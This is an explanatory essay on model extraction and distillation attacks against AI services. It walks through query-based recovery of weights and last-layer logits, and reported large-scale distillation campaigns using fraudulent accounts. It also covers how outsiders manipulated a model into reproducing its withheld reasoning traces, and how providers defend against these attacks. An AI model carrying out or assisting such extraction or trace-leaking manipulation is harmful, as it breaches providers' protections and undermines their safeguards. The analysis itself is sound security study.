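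An attacker can recover a simple model completely by querying it. Suppose a service scores each input with the formula 2a + 3b + 1 and keeps the three numbers secret. The attacker submits a = 0, b = 0 and gets 1. He submits a = 1, b = 0 and gets 3, and a = 0, b = 1 and gets 4. Subtracting 1 from the last two answers gives him the weights 2 and 3. Recovering a formula like this with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

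Tramèr and colleagues first studied the general problem of extracting a model through queries in 2016. They extracted linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with a moderate number of queries, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). In 2017, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for a deeper image classifier on the classifier's answers, then used the substitute to alter images so that they also fooled the original. By 2020, others had copied language classifiers by sending them random text. In 2022, Xu and colleagues showed that a copy can outperform the original on some benchmarks, according to *Let Them Steal* (2026).

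Attackers have also recovered part of the weights of large commercial models. The last layer of a language model turns a few thousand internal numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary of tokens, so the scores can't vary independently. Suppose a model has only one internal number, and its last layer multiplies that number by 2, 1 and −1 to score three tokens. Every set of scores is then a multiple of (2, 1, −1), so an attacker who sees one set knows the layer, apart from its overall scale.

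*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, reports that an attack of this kind in 2024 recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20. The estimated cost for gpt-3.5-turbo was under $2,000. Providers then restricted the features that revealed the scores. The attack doesn't recover the other layers, which hold most of the weights. The survey also cites an earlier finding that models trained to imitate a stronger one learn mostly its style and little of its ability.

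More recent attempts at copying have been much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Distillation* means training one model on another's answers. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) extended the accusation to six companies. It says distillation is the core of these companies' strategies and significantly reduced their development times and costs, which would mean that imitation now transfers more than style.

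An opponent of a bounded system may need only a poor copy of it. The smuggler wants to know how to paint one truck so that the camera model doesn't recognise it, and Papernot's substitute model shows that he can look for the answer on a copy, even one that doesn't recognise every truck.

Weights are also hard to replace, because a useful replacement has to behave differently where the old model was weak, and that takes another training run. Reordering the network's internal units would change the weights in seconds, but the network would behave exactly as before. A small camera model might retrain overnight, but if it learns from the same data, it will probably keep many of the same weaknesses.

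MiniMax's campaign shows that weights also differ from keys in what happens when they are replaced. A new key makes whatever an attacker knew about the old one useless. But when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The new model gave MiniMax something better to copy, and the answers MiniMax had already collected were still useful.

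Developers have become better at blocking extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods reduce the amount of data that copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. MiniMax's campaign produced over 13 million exchanges, so a 99% cut would still have left about 130,000, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. There is little independent evidence, because Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

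A bounded system's resistance to opponents shouldn't depend on secret weights, because opponents may learn what they need from its answers. But companies have other good reasons to guard weights. They may not want competitors to have their work for free, and Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Secret weights also make it harder for customers to check what they are paying for. In 2024, researchers used Meta's published weights for four Llama models to check nine companies that sold access to them. At 11 of the 31 access points tested, the answers followed a different distribution from those produced with the published weights. Zhou and colleagues explain that customers of a model with secret weights can only compare its current answers with its past ones.

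### What developers publish and withhold in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they want their models to follow, in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They also publish long reports on risks and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to get around the model's restrictions, prompt injection and evasion of monitoring, and includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, safeguards, the company's own use of the models and the threats it considered.

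Outsiders do read these documents. Four days after OpenAI published the second card, Mowshowitz (2026) went through it section by section, including its safeguards, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But OpenAI discloses much less than Kerckhoffs asked for. It doesn't publish these models' weights, so readers who want to repeat the tests have to query the live service.

OpenAI also withholds *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes while it works out an answer. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September, reports that outsiders extracted some of this text anyway. They manipulated exchanges with the model until it reproduced its own reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. Keeping the encryption keys secret didn't protect text that the model itself could repeat.

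OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes several layers of defence, including model training, detection and action against accounts. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises how two of them work. One scans the text that the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. The other drops the stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier message in the conversation. On OpenAI's internal test, the attack success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces.

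O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. That objection is strong for a bounded system. The reasoning behind a patrol's odds is part of the design, so an auditor should be able to read it. Only the reasoning that reveals a particular draw needs to stay secret, and only until the patrol is over.

Developers also withhold some details of how they detect copying. Anthropic names its general methods, such as classifiers and tracking coordinated accounts, and gives one approximate example of a suspicious prompt. It shares more specific technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which fits Swire's category of information sharing.

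The withheld items compare as follows on the two tests for a secret:

| Withheld item | Easy to replace? | Can opponents extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Partly, and they can copy abilities without them |
| Reasoning traces | No, because a leaked trace stays useful | Yes, though less often than before |
| Signs used to detect copying | Yes | Probably, by seeing which accounts get blocked |
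| Encryption keys and passwords | Yes | Not through queries, if the model never sees them |

Only the encryption keys and passwords pass both tests. The detection signs come closest among the rest, because a company can change them without retraining its model. But the three US agencies report that copiers check the answers they receive for evidence of countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks them. The detection signs are therefore more like the patrol's weekly timetable than its seed, and companies have to keep changing them as opponents learn what triggers a block.
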